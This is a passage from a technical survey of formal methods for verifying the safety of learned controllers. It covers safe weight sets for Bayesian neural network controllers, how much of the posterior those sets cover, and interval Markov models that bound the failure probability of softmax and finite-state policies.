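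Networks with random weights in all layers had smaller verified boxes in all three tasks. The cause is unclear because these networks also had a narrower prior than the others. Three of the six bootstrapped results are exactly 2σ, so that may have been the largest radius that Lechner and colleagues tried. A box with a radius of 0.5σ per weight contains very little of the probability in a posterior over dozens of weights.

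The runtimes are short because the networks are tiny. For the pendulum, the solver must encode the policy's 16 hidden units once and the invariant network's 12 units twice, for the current and next states. That makes 40 on-off choices, or about a trillion combinations, before counting the choices needed for the signs of the inputs and the piecewise-linear dynamics. The solver can discard most combinations without examining them, but each additional unit can double the number of combinations.

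### Safe exploration

A verified box can also support training. Reinforcement learning needs some randomness in the controller's actions to discover better behaviour, but ordinary random exploration can cause accidents. Lechner and colleagues propose sampling weights only from the verified box, so that training runs are random but surely safe. After each gradient step, they move any mean weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge, so the existing proof also covers the new mean controller.

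The proof doesn't cover random draws around the new mean, because a box of the same radius around that mean extends outside the old box. Lechner and colleagues' algorithm therefore computes a new safe ε at every iteration. If each computation took 154 seconds, as it did for collision avoidance, 1,000 updates would take almost two days, although small updates might allow faster checks. The algorithm also needs a safe policy to start from. They only sketch the algorithm and don't test it in an experiment.

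*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) tested a closely related idea. It computes one box of safe weights for a policy that has learned a task, then clips every update to that box while the policy learns a new task. Each weight has its own radius, and the algorithm maximises the volume of the box. The method was tested in Frozen Lake, a small grid world where the agent must avoid holes in the ice. Averaged over ten training runs, only 10% of episodes on the old task were safe after fine-tuning without constraints, compared with 60% for a common method that penalises changes to important weights and 100% with clipping. All three approaches solved the new task.

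The guarantee in *SafeAdapt* is much easier to obtain than one for a BNN controller because it applies to finite sets of states and actions. A program can list every state with an unsafe action and check that each policy in the box avoids that action there. The condition also requires a safe action in each of these states, so the safe states serve as the invariant. Anisimov and colleagues assume that the deployed policy always takes its highest-scoring action, which they say avoids a formal analysis of random sampling. Their box therefore covers many deterministic controllers but no controller that samples its actions.

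Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, also restrict updates in weight space, but they replace the proof over a box with sampled runs. Their algorithm evaluates safety for a few candidate updates, assumes a limit on how sharply the safety measures can change between them, and projects each update onto the region that the evaluations and this limit allow. It estimates the limit from observed changes and raises it when an update exceeds it. In practice, the safety measures cover a curated set of critical scenarios. The method needs much less computation than a proof for every weight, but its practical guarantee covers only those scenarios and depends on the assumed limit.

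### Safe commands first, safe weights second

Zeng and colleagues instead start by finding the commands that keep the system safe, ignoring the BNN's random weights, and then look for weights that produce only safe commands. Their system follows the continuous-time equation ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x.

Their certificate is a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

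- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, B is increasing along the motion of the system.

To reach an unsafe state, a run would have to take B from non-negative to negative. B would therefore have to pass through zero on the way down, which the third condition forbids.

Zeng and colleagues first simulate the controller whose weights equal the posterior means and fit a polynomial p(x) to its commands at the states it visits. They then search for a barrier certificate that works for every command between p(x) − γ and p(x) + γ, and make γ as large as possible. The proof is valid even if the fit is poor, because a later step compares each network with p itself. A poor fit only leaves less of the margin γ for variation caused by the random weights.

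In continuous time, the toy car moves sideways at u metres per second. Suppose p(x) = −0.5·x and the true command may differ from it by up to γ. Take B(x) = c² − x², which is zero at a distance c from the centre. At that distance, B increases at a rate of at least c² − 2cγ, which is positive if γ is less than c/2. With the barrier at 1 metre, the certificate therefore holds for errors below 0.5 metres per second. With the barrier just inside the unsafe region's edge at 1.5 metres, the limit is almost 0.75. Because the barrier and the tolerance depend on each other, the method optimises them together.

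For systems described by polynomials, this search becomes a sum-of-squares programme. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative, so writing a condition in that form proves it for all states. The method treats the error in the command as an extra variable and adds a term that accounts for its limits of −γ and γ. Not every non-negative polynomial is a sum of squares, so the γ it finds may be smaller than the true maximum. The problem is also non-convex, so the solver may not find the best answer.

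### Collecting boxes of weights

Once γ is fixed, the algorithm draws up to 5,000 weight vectors from the posterior and builds a small box around each one. A box passes if every network in it stays within γ of p(x) at every state in the domain, the region of states that the analysis covers. To check this, the algorithm divides the domain into cells and finds the largest difference between any network in the box and p at the centre of each cell. It then adds the most that the difference could grow between the centre and the edge of the cell, calculated from a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function can change. If the total is at most γ in every cell, the box passes. The union of the boxes that pass is the safe weight set.

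The test can reject safe weights. For the toy car with the controller u = −w·x, every non-negative w is safe in continuous time, because the car never moves away from the centre. Suppose the domain extends 2 metres to each side and γ is 0.7. The test accepts only weights within 0.35 of the mean, because a larger difference changes u by more than γ at the edge of the domain. It rejects w = 0.9, even though that weight would steer the car back faster than the mean controller.

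In exchange, the boxes can be combined freely. Every weight in every box produces a command within γ of p(x), and one barrier certificate covers all such commands, so the proof still holds if the controller switches between boxes. This would fail if each box had its own invariant, as it did for the system with the pair (a, b). For the same reason, boxes with separate invariants from Lechner and colleagues' method can't simply be merged when the controller redraws its weights at every step.

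### Larger boxes and larger systems

Zeng and colleagues ran their method on the six networks that Lechner and colleagues had published. To compare radii, they used the box in each union that contains the posterior mean. For the networks with random weights from the second layer on, the box's radius was 2.0σ on the linear system, 2.4σ on the pendulum and 3.4σ on collision avoidance, while Lechner and colleagues had obtained 2σ on all three. For the networks with random weights in all layers, the radii on the same three systems were 2.3σ, 2.4σ and 3.0σ, compared with 0.5σ, 1.5σ and 1.5σ for Lechner and colleagues.

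The comparison favours the newer method, but Lechner and colleagues' proofs cover systems that move in steps, whereas the theory of Zeng and colleagues applies to continuous motion. A system that moves in steps can jump over a barrier that a continuous path would have to touch. With w = 2.5, the toy car is safe in continuous time, but in discrete steps it goes from 1 metre on one side of the centre to 1.5 metres on the other, which is unsafe.

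Zeng and colleagues also tested six nonlinear systems. For each, they generated training data with a model predictive controller and used variational inference to train a BNN with 16 hidden units and random weights in all layers. The table gives the number of state variables, the γ they found and the radius of the box around the mean.

| System | State variables | γ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin's car | 2 | 0.3 | 2.6σ |
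| Oscillator | 2 | 0.1 | 3.0σ |
| Academic 3D | 3 | 1.6 | 2.7σ |
| Bicycle steering | 3 | 0.7 | 3.0σ |
| Chesi 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 2.9σ |
| LALO20 | 7 | 0.1 | 2.9σ |

LALO20 comes from a model of the chemical oscillations in slime mould cells. The verified radius barely changes between two and seven state variables, but these results don't show how computing time grows, because the tables list no runtimes. Zeng and colleagues conclude that dividing up the state space is the main obstacle to efficiency. With ten cells along each axis, two variables need 100 cells and seven need 10 million, and each candidate box may require a check in every cell.

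### Where the proofs stop

Both methods prove safety for a mathematical model, and both restrict the form of that model. Lechner and colleagues' encoding needs ReLU or other piecewise-linear units, and their experiments used only piecewise-linear systems. Zeng and colleagues assume polynomial systems and a single command, though they argue that approximations could extend the method to other systems and that it could handle several commands in a similar way. Their definition of safety applies only while the state remains in the chosen domain, so the theorem does not guarantee safety after a run leaves the domain.

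Neither method includes environmental noise, and both papers leave it to future work. Bounded noise should fit into both methods. In the step-by-step method, it would be one more unknown for the solver. In the continuous method, a disturbance that adds up to 0.2 to the command would use up 0.2 of γ, leaving less for the random weights. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it generally makes it impossible to guarantee safety with certainty, whatever the weights are.

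There are few direct successors, and no later method up to autumn 2026 appears to prove sure safety over an infinite horizon for a BNN controller. The 2025 review of the field *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* describes only one method in its entry on safe weight sets, and the description matches the method of Lechner and colleagues.

The same reasoning also applies when the controller is deterministic and the uncertainty is about the system. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) considers systems whose equations are written in terms of a learned energy function. It takes a set of parameter values that holds at least 1 − η of the posterior probability and requires one control law to satisfy the barrier condition for every value in the set. The controlled system then stays safe for all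 time with probability at least 1 − η.

Methods for finding certificates have meanwhile improved for control loops without random controllers. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cycle of training and checking with a single training procedure. Its loss function uses guaranteed ranges for the certificate over whole regions of states, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. Li and colleagues describe bound propagation as a more scalable alternative to the mixed-integer and sum-of-squares programmes that the two BNN methods use. Extending either approach to a BNN controller would mean computing ranges over the weights as well as the states. *SafeAdapt* already does this for a box of weights, using a simple form of bound propagation, but only for finitely many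 states and a policy that doesn't sample its actions.

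## How much of the posterior a safe weight set covers

The mass of a weight set is the probability that a draw from the posterior lands in it. If the mass is close to zero, a proof over the set covers almost none of the controllers that the BNN would draw. A box with a radius of 2σ for every weight can have little mass. Each normally distributed weight falls within 2σ of its mean with a probability of about 95%, but a weight vector lies in the box only if all its weights do, and even a small network has dozens of weights.

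### From a radius to a mass

Suppose a network has d weights (counting offsets) with independent Gaussian posteriors, as variational inference usually assumes. One weight lies within r standard deviations of its mean with probability erf(r/√2), where erf is the error function, a standard integral of the bell curve. Because the weights are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the mass of the box is

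mass(r, d) = erf(r/√2)ᵈ

| Random weights | Mass at 1σ | Mass at 2σ | Mass at 3σ | Radius for 95% mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.997 | 1.96σ |
| 17 | 0.0015 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 2.97σ |
| 97 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.011 | 0.77 | 3.47σ |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁶ | 6 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.07 | 4.05σ |

With 97 weights, a typical draw has four or five weights more than 2σ from their means, and one is enough to put the draw outside a box of radius 2σ. To hold 95% of the posterior, the box must contain each weight with probability 0.95^(1/97), or about 0.9995, which requires a radius of about 3.5σ. This radius grows slowly with the number of weights, but if the radius is fixed, the posterior mass inside the box shrinks exponentially as weights are added.

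### The published masses

Zeng and colleagues calculated the posterior masses of the boxes that Lechner and colleagues had verified and compared them with the masses of their own sets. The table also gives the mass of the single box around the posterior mean in each of their unions.

| Task | Random weights | Lechner and colleagues' box | Zeng and colleagues' box around the mean | Zeng and colleagues' union |
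|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | second layer on | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Linear system | all layers | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Pendulum | second layer on | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Pendulum | all layers | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Collision avoidance | second layer on | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Collision avoidance | all layers | 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The box with radius 0.5σ on the linear system has the smallest mass. One weight lies within 0.5σ of its mean with probability 0.383, and 0.383⁹⁷ is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹, so the formula gives the published figure if the network has 97 random weights.

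That count does not match the policy Lechner and colleagues describe, which has two inputs, 16 hidden units and one output, and therefore 65 weights and offsets. With 65, the box would have a mass of about 8 × 10⁻²⁸. The other published masses for networks with random weights in all layers also fit only if the first layer has twice as many inputs as the paper lists. This may be because the stored networks have separate weights for the positive and negative parts of each input, as in the solver encoding, but neither paper mentions this. Zeng and colleagues' own six networks fit the ordinary count, from 65 weights for two state variables to 145 for seven. The discrepancy makes no practical difference, since 8 × 10⁻²⁸ is also effectively zero.

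The collision avoidance results may not be directly comparable. Lechner and colleagues' policy for this task has three outputs, so it has 51 random weights from the second layer on, and a box of radius 3.4σ would cover about 0.97 of the posterior. The reported 0.99 fits a policy with one output, which would have 17 such weights, and Zeng and colleagues' method assumes one output.

The masses of the unions are harder to check. A box of radius rσ around a randomly drawn weight vector has an average mass of erf(r/2)ᵈ, because the difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of √2·σ. For the linear system with random weights in all layers, the box around the mean has a radius of 2.3σ. If all 5,000 sampled boxes had that radius, passed the check and never overlapped, they would hold about 0.12 of the posterior on average. The reported union holds 0.90, which means many of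 its boxes must be wider than the one around the mean. Zeng and colleagues do not report the boxes' widths or how many passed.

Lechner and colleagues' boxes are small partly because one value of ε applies to every weight, so the most sensitive weights limit all the others. Suppose 10 of 97 weights can move by only 1σ while the other 87 can move by 4σ. A box with a common radius of 1σ has a posterior mass of 8 × 10⁻¹⁷, compared with 0.022 for a box with separate radii. A BNN controller could use separate radii, as *SafeAdapt* does, but the algorithm would need to maximise the box's mass instead of its volume.

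### Drawing weights from the safe set

If the controller draws whole weight vectors and rejects those outside a safe set of mass m, it needs 1/m draws on average. That is 1.2 draws for a mass of 0.82 and 2.2 for a mass of 0.45. For a mass of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ it is almost 3 × 10⁴⁰ draws, which would take nearly 10²⁴ years at a billion draws per second.

When the weights are independent, a program can sample from a box with much less computation than by redrawing whole vectors. It draws each weight separately and redraws only that weight if it falls outside its interval. For the box with radius 0.5σ, each weight takes 2.6 draws on average, or about 250 draws for all 97, and the result has exactly the same distribution. For a union of disjoint boxes, the program first picks a box with probability proportional to its mass and then draws each weight within it. If the posterior has correlated weights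 or exists only as a list of samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the program may only be able to draw and reject whole vectors, and a set with a tiny mass is then unusable.

A controller that redraws its weights at every step must also find a safe draw before the step's deadline. If the safe set has a posterior mass of 0.82, ten draws in a row all miss it with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. At 100 steps per second, that happens about once every three days. A controller limited to ten draws therefore needs a fallback, such as a stored weight vector from the safe set, which the safety proof also covers.

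### What rejection does to the BNN

Rejection replaces the trained posterior q with a truncated distribution, which is q(w)/m inside the safe set and zero outside it, where m is the probability mass q assigns to the safe set. For a single draw, truncation changes the probability of any event by at most 1 − m. With a mass of 0.95, the probability that the controller steers left in a given state can change by at most 0.05. With a mass of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹, the bound is practically 1, so the trained posterior is almost useless for predicting how the restricted controller behaves.

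Truncation also makes the controller look more certain. Cutting a Gaussian at 0.5σ on either side of the mean reduces its standard deviation to 28% of the original. Cuts at 1.5σ, 2σ and 3σ leave 74%, 88% and 99%. In the toy car with u = −w·x, a cut at 0.5σ would reduce the standard deviation of the command at x = 1 from 0.1 to 0.028. If the car hands over to a human when its sampled commands differ by more than some threshold, truncation would make it hand over less often, even though it had no new data about the road.

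An engineer can avoid this problem by sampling weights from two distributions. The program uses weights from the full posterior to estimate uncertainty, but never applies the commands they produce. The weights that steer the car come from the safe set. The proof still holds because it concerns only the weights that steer the car.

There is also a Bayesian argument for truncation. If q were the exact posterior, the truncated distribution would be the posterior under the original prior restricted to the set. A designer who knows in advance that unsafe controllers are unacceptable could have chosen that prior. But a verified set also leaves out many safe weights because the proof method could not verify them, which is no reason to doubt that they fit the data. The argument is much stronger for a set that holds 95% of the posterior than for a box that holds almost none of it.

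### Certifying a probability for the network alone

The method of building boxes around sampled weights and adding up their masses comes from work on BNNs outside control loops. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, take a set T of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, and define the network's probabilistic safety as

P_safe(T, S) = Pr[ f_w(x) is in S for every x in T ]

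where f_w is the network with weights w, and the probability is over the posterior. One draw of the weights has to work for all the inputs. This is stricter than asking for a high probability at each input separately. Suppose there are ten inputs and ten equally likely weight vectors, each of which fails on a different input. Every input then has a 90% chance of an acceptable output, but P_safe is zero because no weight vector works for all ten.

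P_safe is the posterior mass of the set of weight vectors whose networks map every input in T into S. Nobody can compute that set exactly for a realistic network, but the total mass of any disjoint boxes inside it is a certified lower bound on P_safe. The algorithm builds boxes around sampled weight vectors, as Zeng and colleagues' later method does, and keeps a box if every network in it maps all of T into S. It then merges overlapping boxes, computes each box's mass with the error function, and adds up the masses. Wider boxes hold more of the posterior but are more likely to fail the check. A poor choice of boxes makes the bound loose but still valid.

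Wicker and colleagues check a box with either of two versions of bound propagation. One version, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input lies between −3 and 2, the smallest and largest products occur at the endpoints of those ranges, so the product lies between −3.3 and 2.2. The program adds up the ranges of the products and applies the activation function to the total.

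Interval bounds are loose because they don't account for units sharing inputs. Suppose an input x between 1 and 2 feeds two units through weights w₁ and w₂, both between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output is the first unit minus the second. Each unit lies between 0.9 and 2.2, so interval propagation bounds the output above by 1.3. But the output equals (w₁ − w₂)·x, which is at most 0.4.

Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on x and the weights. For a weight w between w_L and w_U and an input x of at least x_L, it uses the inequalities

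w_L·x + w·x_L − w_L·x_L ≤ w·x ≤ w_U·x + w·x_L − w_U·x_L

In the example, the first unit is at most 1.1x + w₁ − 1.1 and the second is at least 0.9x + w₂ − 0.9. The output is therefore at most 0.2x + w₁ − w₂ − 0.2, whose largest value is 0.4, the true maximum of the output. In larger networks the linear bounds are not exact, but they are usually tighter than the interval bounds and take more computation.

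Wicker and colleagues tested both versions on an aircraft collision avoidance network with 512 hidden units, which recommends one of nine manoeuvres, such as climbing or descending. Two properties require the network to recommend a particular manoeuvre throughout a region of inputs. Interval propagation certified probabilities of at least 0.974 and 0.970 for these, and linear propagation raised the bounds to 0.980 and 0.987. Linear propagation took about five times as long, with 723 seconds against 136 for the first property. The other two properties rule out a manoeuvre in a region, and both versions certified 0.9999 for them.

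These high masses depend on a narrow posterior. The network has about 7,200 weights and offsets, and the algorithm drew 10,500 weight vectors for the first property and 9,000 for the second. The formula for the average mass of a sampled box implies that the boxes' masses can add up to 0.97 only if their radii average at least 4.5σ. With equal radii, a single box of that size around the posterior mean would already hold 96% of the posterior. Sampling thousands of boxes therefore adds little in a network this large, and the result depends mainly on whether the network stays safe when all its weights change by several standard deviations at once.

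The method can also handle much larger networks. Wicker and colleagues certified classifiers of handwritten digits against small changes to the pixels. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, or about 670,000 weights, their average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled weight vectors. But for networks with two hidden layers, they allowed each pixel to change by only 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Closed-loop verification places much stricter requirements on each weight vector. In Zeng and colleagues' method, every network in a box has to stay close to the reference controller over the whole domain, so it is unfair to compare the methods by setting a million weights in one problem against 16 hidden units in the other.

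When the weights are independent Gaussians under the posterior, the error function gives the probability mass of each box exactly. For correlated weights or samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Wicker and colleagues propose estimating the masses by Monte Carlo sampling. The proof that every network in a box is safe still holds, but the total probability becomes a statistical estimate with sampling error.

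## Softmax policies: bounding the failure probability with a finite model

The weights of a softmax policy are fixed, and the randomness comes from the choice of action. Every action has a positive probability in every state, because an exponential is never zero. Requiring, as for a safe weight set, that no action the policy might take ever leads to an unsafe state is therefore too strict for almost any softmax policy. A softmax policy is surely safe over N steps only if every sequence of N actions is safe, in which case any other policy with the same actions is surely safe too, so the test depends on the system and not on the network.

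The toy car, which can move 0.5 metres left, stay, or move 0.5 metres right, fails the test from every starting point because three moves towards the nearer edge always take it at least 1.5 metres from the centre. A policy that almost always steers towards the centre therefore fails just as one that steers at random does. To tell the two apart, a verifier has to bound the probability of failure.

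### A finite model of the loop

Bacci and Parker model the policy and its environment as one Markov process over a continuous set of states. In state s, the policy takes action a with probability π(s, a), and a known deterministic function E gives the next state, E(s, a). The failure probability from a single starting state can be computed recursively over a finite tree of action sequences. An infinite set of starting states would require infinitely many such trees, so Bacci and Parker group the states into regions called abstract states.

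Their regions are template polyhedra. A template fixes the directions of the faces in advance, so each region needs only one number per face, its offset. Axis-aligned faces give boxes. A box that contains a slow car close to the one ahead and a fast car far from it must also contain a fast car close to it. Adding diagonal faces allows a region to contain the first two cases and exclude the third.

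The program starts with regions that cover the initial states. For each region and each action, it computes a new region that contains every possible next state. To do this, it finds how far the next states extend in each template direction and uses the results as the new offsets. It repeats this for the required number of steps. A new region may also contain states that no run reaches, which can loosen the final bound but cannot make it wrong. If a region contains a failure state, the whole region counts as failed.

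The probability of an action varies between the states in a region, so the model can only give it a range. A finite model with such ranges is called an interval Markov decision process (IMDP). Each of its states offers a choice of options, and each option assigns a probability interval to every successor state. Any probability distribution within these intervals is allowed. In Bacci and Parker's IMDP, the program divides each region into pieces, and each option describes the behaviour of the states in one piece.

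### Intervals for a softmax probability

Let z₁, …, z_m be the scores that the network gives to its m actions. The softmax probability of action j is

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠j} exp(zᵢ − z_j))

It rises with the action's own score and falls as any other score rises. If every score zᵢ lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ throughout a region, the probability is therefore highest when z_j is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimum:

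p_j ≤ exp(U_j) / (exp(U_j) + Σ_{i≠j} exp(Lᵢ))

Exchanging L and U gives the lower bound.

This avoids the difficulty that the softmax is not piecewise linear. The scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear functions of the state, so Bacci and Parker compute each score's maximum and minimum over a region by solving two mixed-integer linear programmes. They apply the exponentials afterwards, in a closed formula.

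For example, suppose that the toy car can only move left or right and is between 0.8 and 1.2 metres from the centre. Suppose also that the network scores moving left as 1 + 2x and moving right as x − 1 in this region. The left score lies between 2.6 and 3.4, and the right score between −0.2 and 0.2. So the probability of moving right is at most 1/(1 + e^2.4), or about 0.083, and at least 1/(1 + e^3.6), or about 0.027.

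Moving left takes the region to the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, which is safe. Moving right takes it to the interval from 1.3 to 1.7, which contains unsafe states and so counts as failed. The bound on the one-step failure probability is therefore 0.083. The true worst case is 0.047, at x = 1, because moving right is safe from any position closer to the centre and becomes less likely further out.

Part of the gap arises because the right score is highest at x = 1.2 and the left score is lowest at x = 0.8, so no single state has both values. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly avoids this. The left score exceeds the right one by x + 2, which is at least 2.8 in this region, so the probability of moving right is at most 0.057. For m actions, this takes m(m − 1) integer programmes instead of 2m. That is no more for two or three actions, but for nine it is 72 instead of 18.

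### Solving the model

The remaining calculation is robust value iteration, which works backwards in time and assumes the worst distribution at every step. Let V_k(s) be the upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps from region s. If s is a failed region, V_k(s) = 1 for every k. For any other region, V₀(s) = 0, and for k ≥ 1, V_k(s) is the largest average of V_{k−1} over the successors of s, across all options and allowed distributions.

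To find the worst distribution, the program first sets every successor's probability to its lower limit. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous successor and raising each to its upper limit before moving to the next. In the table, the lower limits add up to 0.88, leaving 0.12 to distribute.

| Move | Interval | Failure bound after the move | Worst-case probability |
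|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.01 to 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Stay | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Left | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The new bound is 0.03 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.82 × 0.01, or about 0.046. Bacci and Parker solve the whole IMDP with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker that computes such probabilities for finite models.

They prove by induction that V_k of a region is at least the true probability of failure within k steps from any state in it. Suppose the claim holds for k − 1 steps, and take a state s in one piece of a region. Each action leads from s to a state in the region that the program computed for that action. The probability of failure from s within k steps is therefore at most the average of V_{k−1} over those regions, weighted by the policy's true action probabilities at s. These probabilities lie within the intervals and add up to 1, so they form one of the distributions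 over which the model maximises, and the average cannot exceed V_k.

Bacci and Parker's published proof has a small gap here. They set every transition probability to the upper end of its interval, but the upper ends in the table add up to 1.10, so they don't form a probability distribution and the IMDP doesn't allow them. The theorem still holds, because the proof can use the true probabilities instead.

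### Deciding where to split a region

Smaller regions give narrower intervals. In the example with two actions, splitting the region at a point just below x = 1 separates out the states from which a move to the right is harmless. In the remaining piece, the left score is at least about 3.0 and the right score is at most 0.2, which lowers the one-step bound from 0.083 to 0.057 even without bounding the difference between the scores.

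Splitting every region in every direction would make the model far too large, so Bacci and Parker sample states from the region, evaluate the policy at each one, and use cross-entropy to choose a cut. Cross-entropy measures how badly one distribution predicts another. One can score a cut by comparing the action probabilities at each sample with the average on its side. Lower scores are better, and a cut scores well if the samples on each side have similar probabilities. Suppose four samples in a row have probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.30 and 0.35 of moving right. A cut in the middle scores 0.37, the other two cuts score 0.43, and leaving the region whole scores 0.46. The samples affect only the choice of cut. The integer programmes then bound the policy's scores again on each piece, so an unlucky sample can loosen the bound but not make it unsound.

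A cut chosen in this way separates states where the policy behaves differently, but those states may not differ in how dangerous they are. At x = 1 the toy car's policy barely changes, but moving right changes from safe to unsafe. A score based only on action probabilities therefore gives no particular reason to cut there.

### Reading a reported bound

Bacci and Parker implemented the method and tested it on reinforcement learning benchmarks. Because the horizon is finite, a bound covers only the steps analyzed, and a longer horizon makes the model larger because the program keeps adding regions.

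The bound also depends on the configuration, such as the template and how finely the program splits the regions. If two configurations cover the same policy, starting states and horizon, both bounds are valid, and the smaller one is the result to report. The larger one overstates the failure probability by at least the difference between them.

A tool can report a bound of 0.0 for a softmax policy for two reasons. The first is that no sequence of actions leads to failure within the horizon from any of the starting states, so the zero is exact and would hold for any other policy with the same actions. The second is that failure is possible but its probability is too small to show. For example, if the scores of two actions differ by 40, the softmax gives the less likely one a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and a program that computes this in double precision as one minus the other probability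 gets exactly zero. Retraining the network could change this second kind of zero. A tool can avoid the ambiguity by rounding upper bounds up and reporting the smallest positive number it can guarantee.

### When the actuators are random instead

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents an earlier method, MOSAIC, which assumes a policy that always takes the action the network rates highest. The randomness comes from the actuators, which may fail to carry out an action or carry it out twice. The probabilities of these faults are known constants, so the abstraction needs no probability intervals and is an ordinary Markov decision process.

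The verifier must determine which action the network takes in each region. Bacci and Parker add a layer to the network whose output is negative exactly where the network chooses a given action. They then bound this output over a box of states. If the upper bound is negative, the network takes the action everywhere in the box, and if the lower bound is positive, it never does. Otherwise the program halves the box and repeats the check on each half. This approach does not work for a softmax policy, because its probabilities generally vary continuously and so are not constant on any box, however small.

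The networks had three layers of 64 units, and each action ran twice with probability 0.2. Over seven steps, the model for balancing a pole on a cart had up to about 75,000 states and took roughly 30 minutes to build and solve. The pendulum's model had about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and took roughly 50 minutes. Unlike the cross-entropy splits, this refinement uses the computed failure bounds, dividing the starting regions where they are too high.

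For part of the pendulum's starting region, the bound was zero, which is much easier to interpret than a zero for a softmax policy. Each step either goes as planned, with probability 0.8, or repeats the action, with probability 0.2. Any sequence of outcomes over seven steps therefore has a probability of at least 0.2⁷, or about 0.00001, which is far too large to be rounded to zero.

*Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2022) treats sensor noise, actuator faults and the policy's randomness as three sources of uncertainty and gives a different algorithm for each. Combining the last two in an IMDP is simple in principle, because the probabilities multiply. In the example with two actions, the policy moves right with a probability between 0.027 and 0.083. If the actuators repeat an action with probability 0.2, the car makes a single move to the right with a probability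 between 0.021 and 0.067 and a double move with a probability between 0.005 and 0.017. The single move is always four times as likely as the double one, but the IMDP keeps only the two intervals and loses this ratio, so its worst case may combine the lowest probability for one with the highest for the other.

### Policies in finite environments

Some environments have finitely many states, and a verifier then needs no regions or integer programmes. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from the initial state and query the policy at every state they reach. The probability of moving from s to s' is

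P(s → s') = Σₐ π(s, a) · T(s, a, s')

where T is the environment's own transition probability. If the policy moves up with probability 0.3 and the move leads to a given state with probability 0.2, that path has probability 0.06. The result is a finite Markov chain with no approximation of the policy, and the model checker Storm computes the probability of interest, with or without a time limit. The method uses the network only to obtain probabilities for one state at a time, so the number of layers hardly matters. The largest of their networks had two layers of 1,024 units.

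They compared three models of each environment. The first follows only the most likely action, the second follows all actions with the policy's probabilities, and the third ignores the policy and gives the highest probability that any choice of actions can achieve.

| Event | Most likely action | Sampled actions | Any actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: a chicken crosses the road | 0.7 (123 states) | 0.7 (496) | 1.0 (496) |
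| Crazy Climber: a climber hits a falling object | 0.0 (8,192) | 1.0 (40,960) | 1.0 (40,960) |
| Avoidance: a collision within 100 steps | 0.84 (625) | 0.84 (15,625) | 1.0 (15,625) |

Gross and Spieker write that the model without a policy has more states than the other two, but in these results it has exactly as many as the model of the sampled policy. This is expected of policies that give every action a positive probability, since they can reach every state that any sequence of actions can reach. For Avoidance, following the sampled actions took 1,325 seconds and following the most likely ones took 1.5 seconds, and the two answers agree to two decimal places.

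In Crazy Climber, always taking the most likely action never leads to a collision, while the sampled policy collides with probability 1. Because this probability has no time limit, even a small chance of a wrong move eventually leads to a collision if the climber can never escape that risk. The probability of 1 doesn't show whether this takes ten steps or ten million, but a bound with a time limit would.

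### Tighter and smaller models

Recent work on IMDPs mostly concerns environmental noise and the choice of a control law. The loss of information that affected the repeated actions also occurs there, and *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) analyses it in general. One of its examples divides the noise into five equally likely ranges and the state space into six regions. Noise in the first range moves the system into region 1 or 2, noise in the second into region 2 or 3, and so on up to region 5 or 6. An IMDP keeps only an upper bound on the probability of each region, which is 0.2 for regions 1 and 6 and 0.4 for the others.

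Suppose that regions 1 to 3 are unsafe. The IMDP includes a distribution with all its probability in those three regions, so its failure bound is 1. But noise in the last two ranges always leads to region 4, 5 or 6, so the failure probability is at most 0.6. Gracia and Lahijanian propose a set-valued model, which assigns a probability of 0.2 to each pair of regions and leaves open only how that probability is divided within the pair. They prove that, for the same division of states and noise, every distribution in this model is also in the IMDP. The set-valued model needs more memory because it has to store the regions in each set. It also assumes a known, fixed probability for each range of noise. A softmax policy's probabilities change with the state, so applying the idea to one would also require a way to bound them.

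Memory is already a problem for ordinary IMDPs, and Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025) call it arguably the main bottleneck of existing abstraction methods. Their method stores only the marginal distributions, one for each state variable. With three variables and 100 intervals along each, a full table needs up to a million probability intervals for each state and action, while the marginals need 300. But a sampled action usually moves several variables at once, so position and velocity, for example, don't change independently. Marginals alone would therefore describe a softmax policy less accurately than they describe independent noise.

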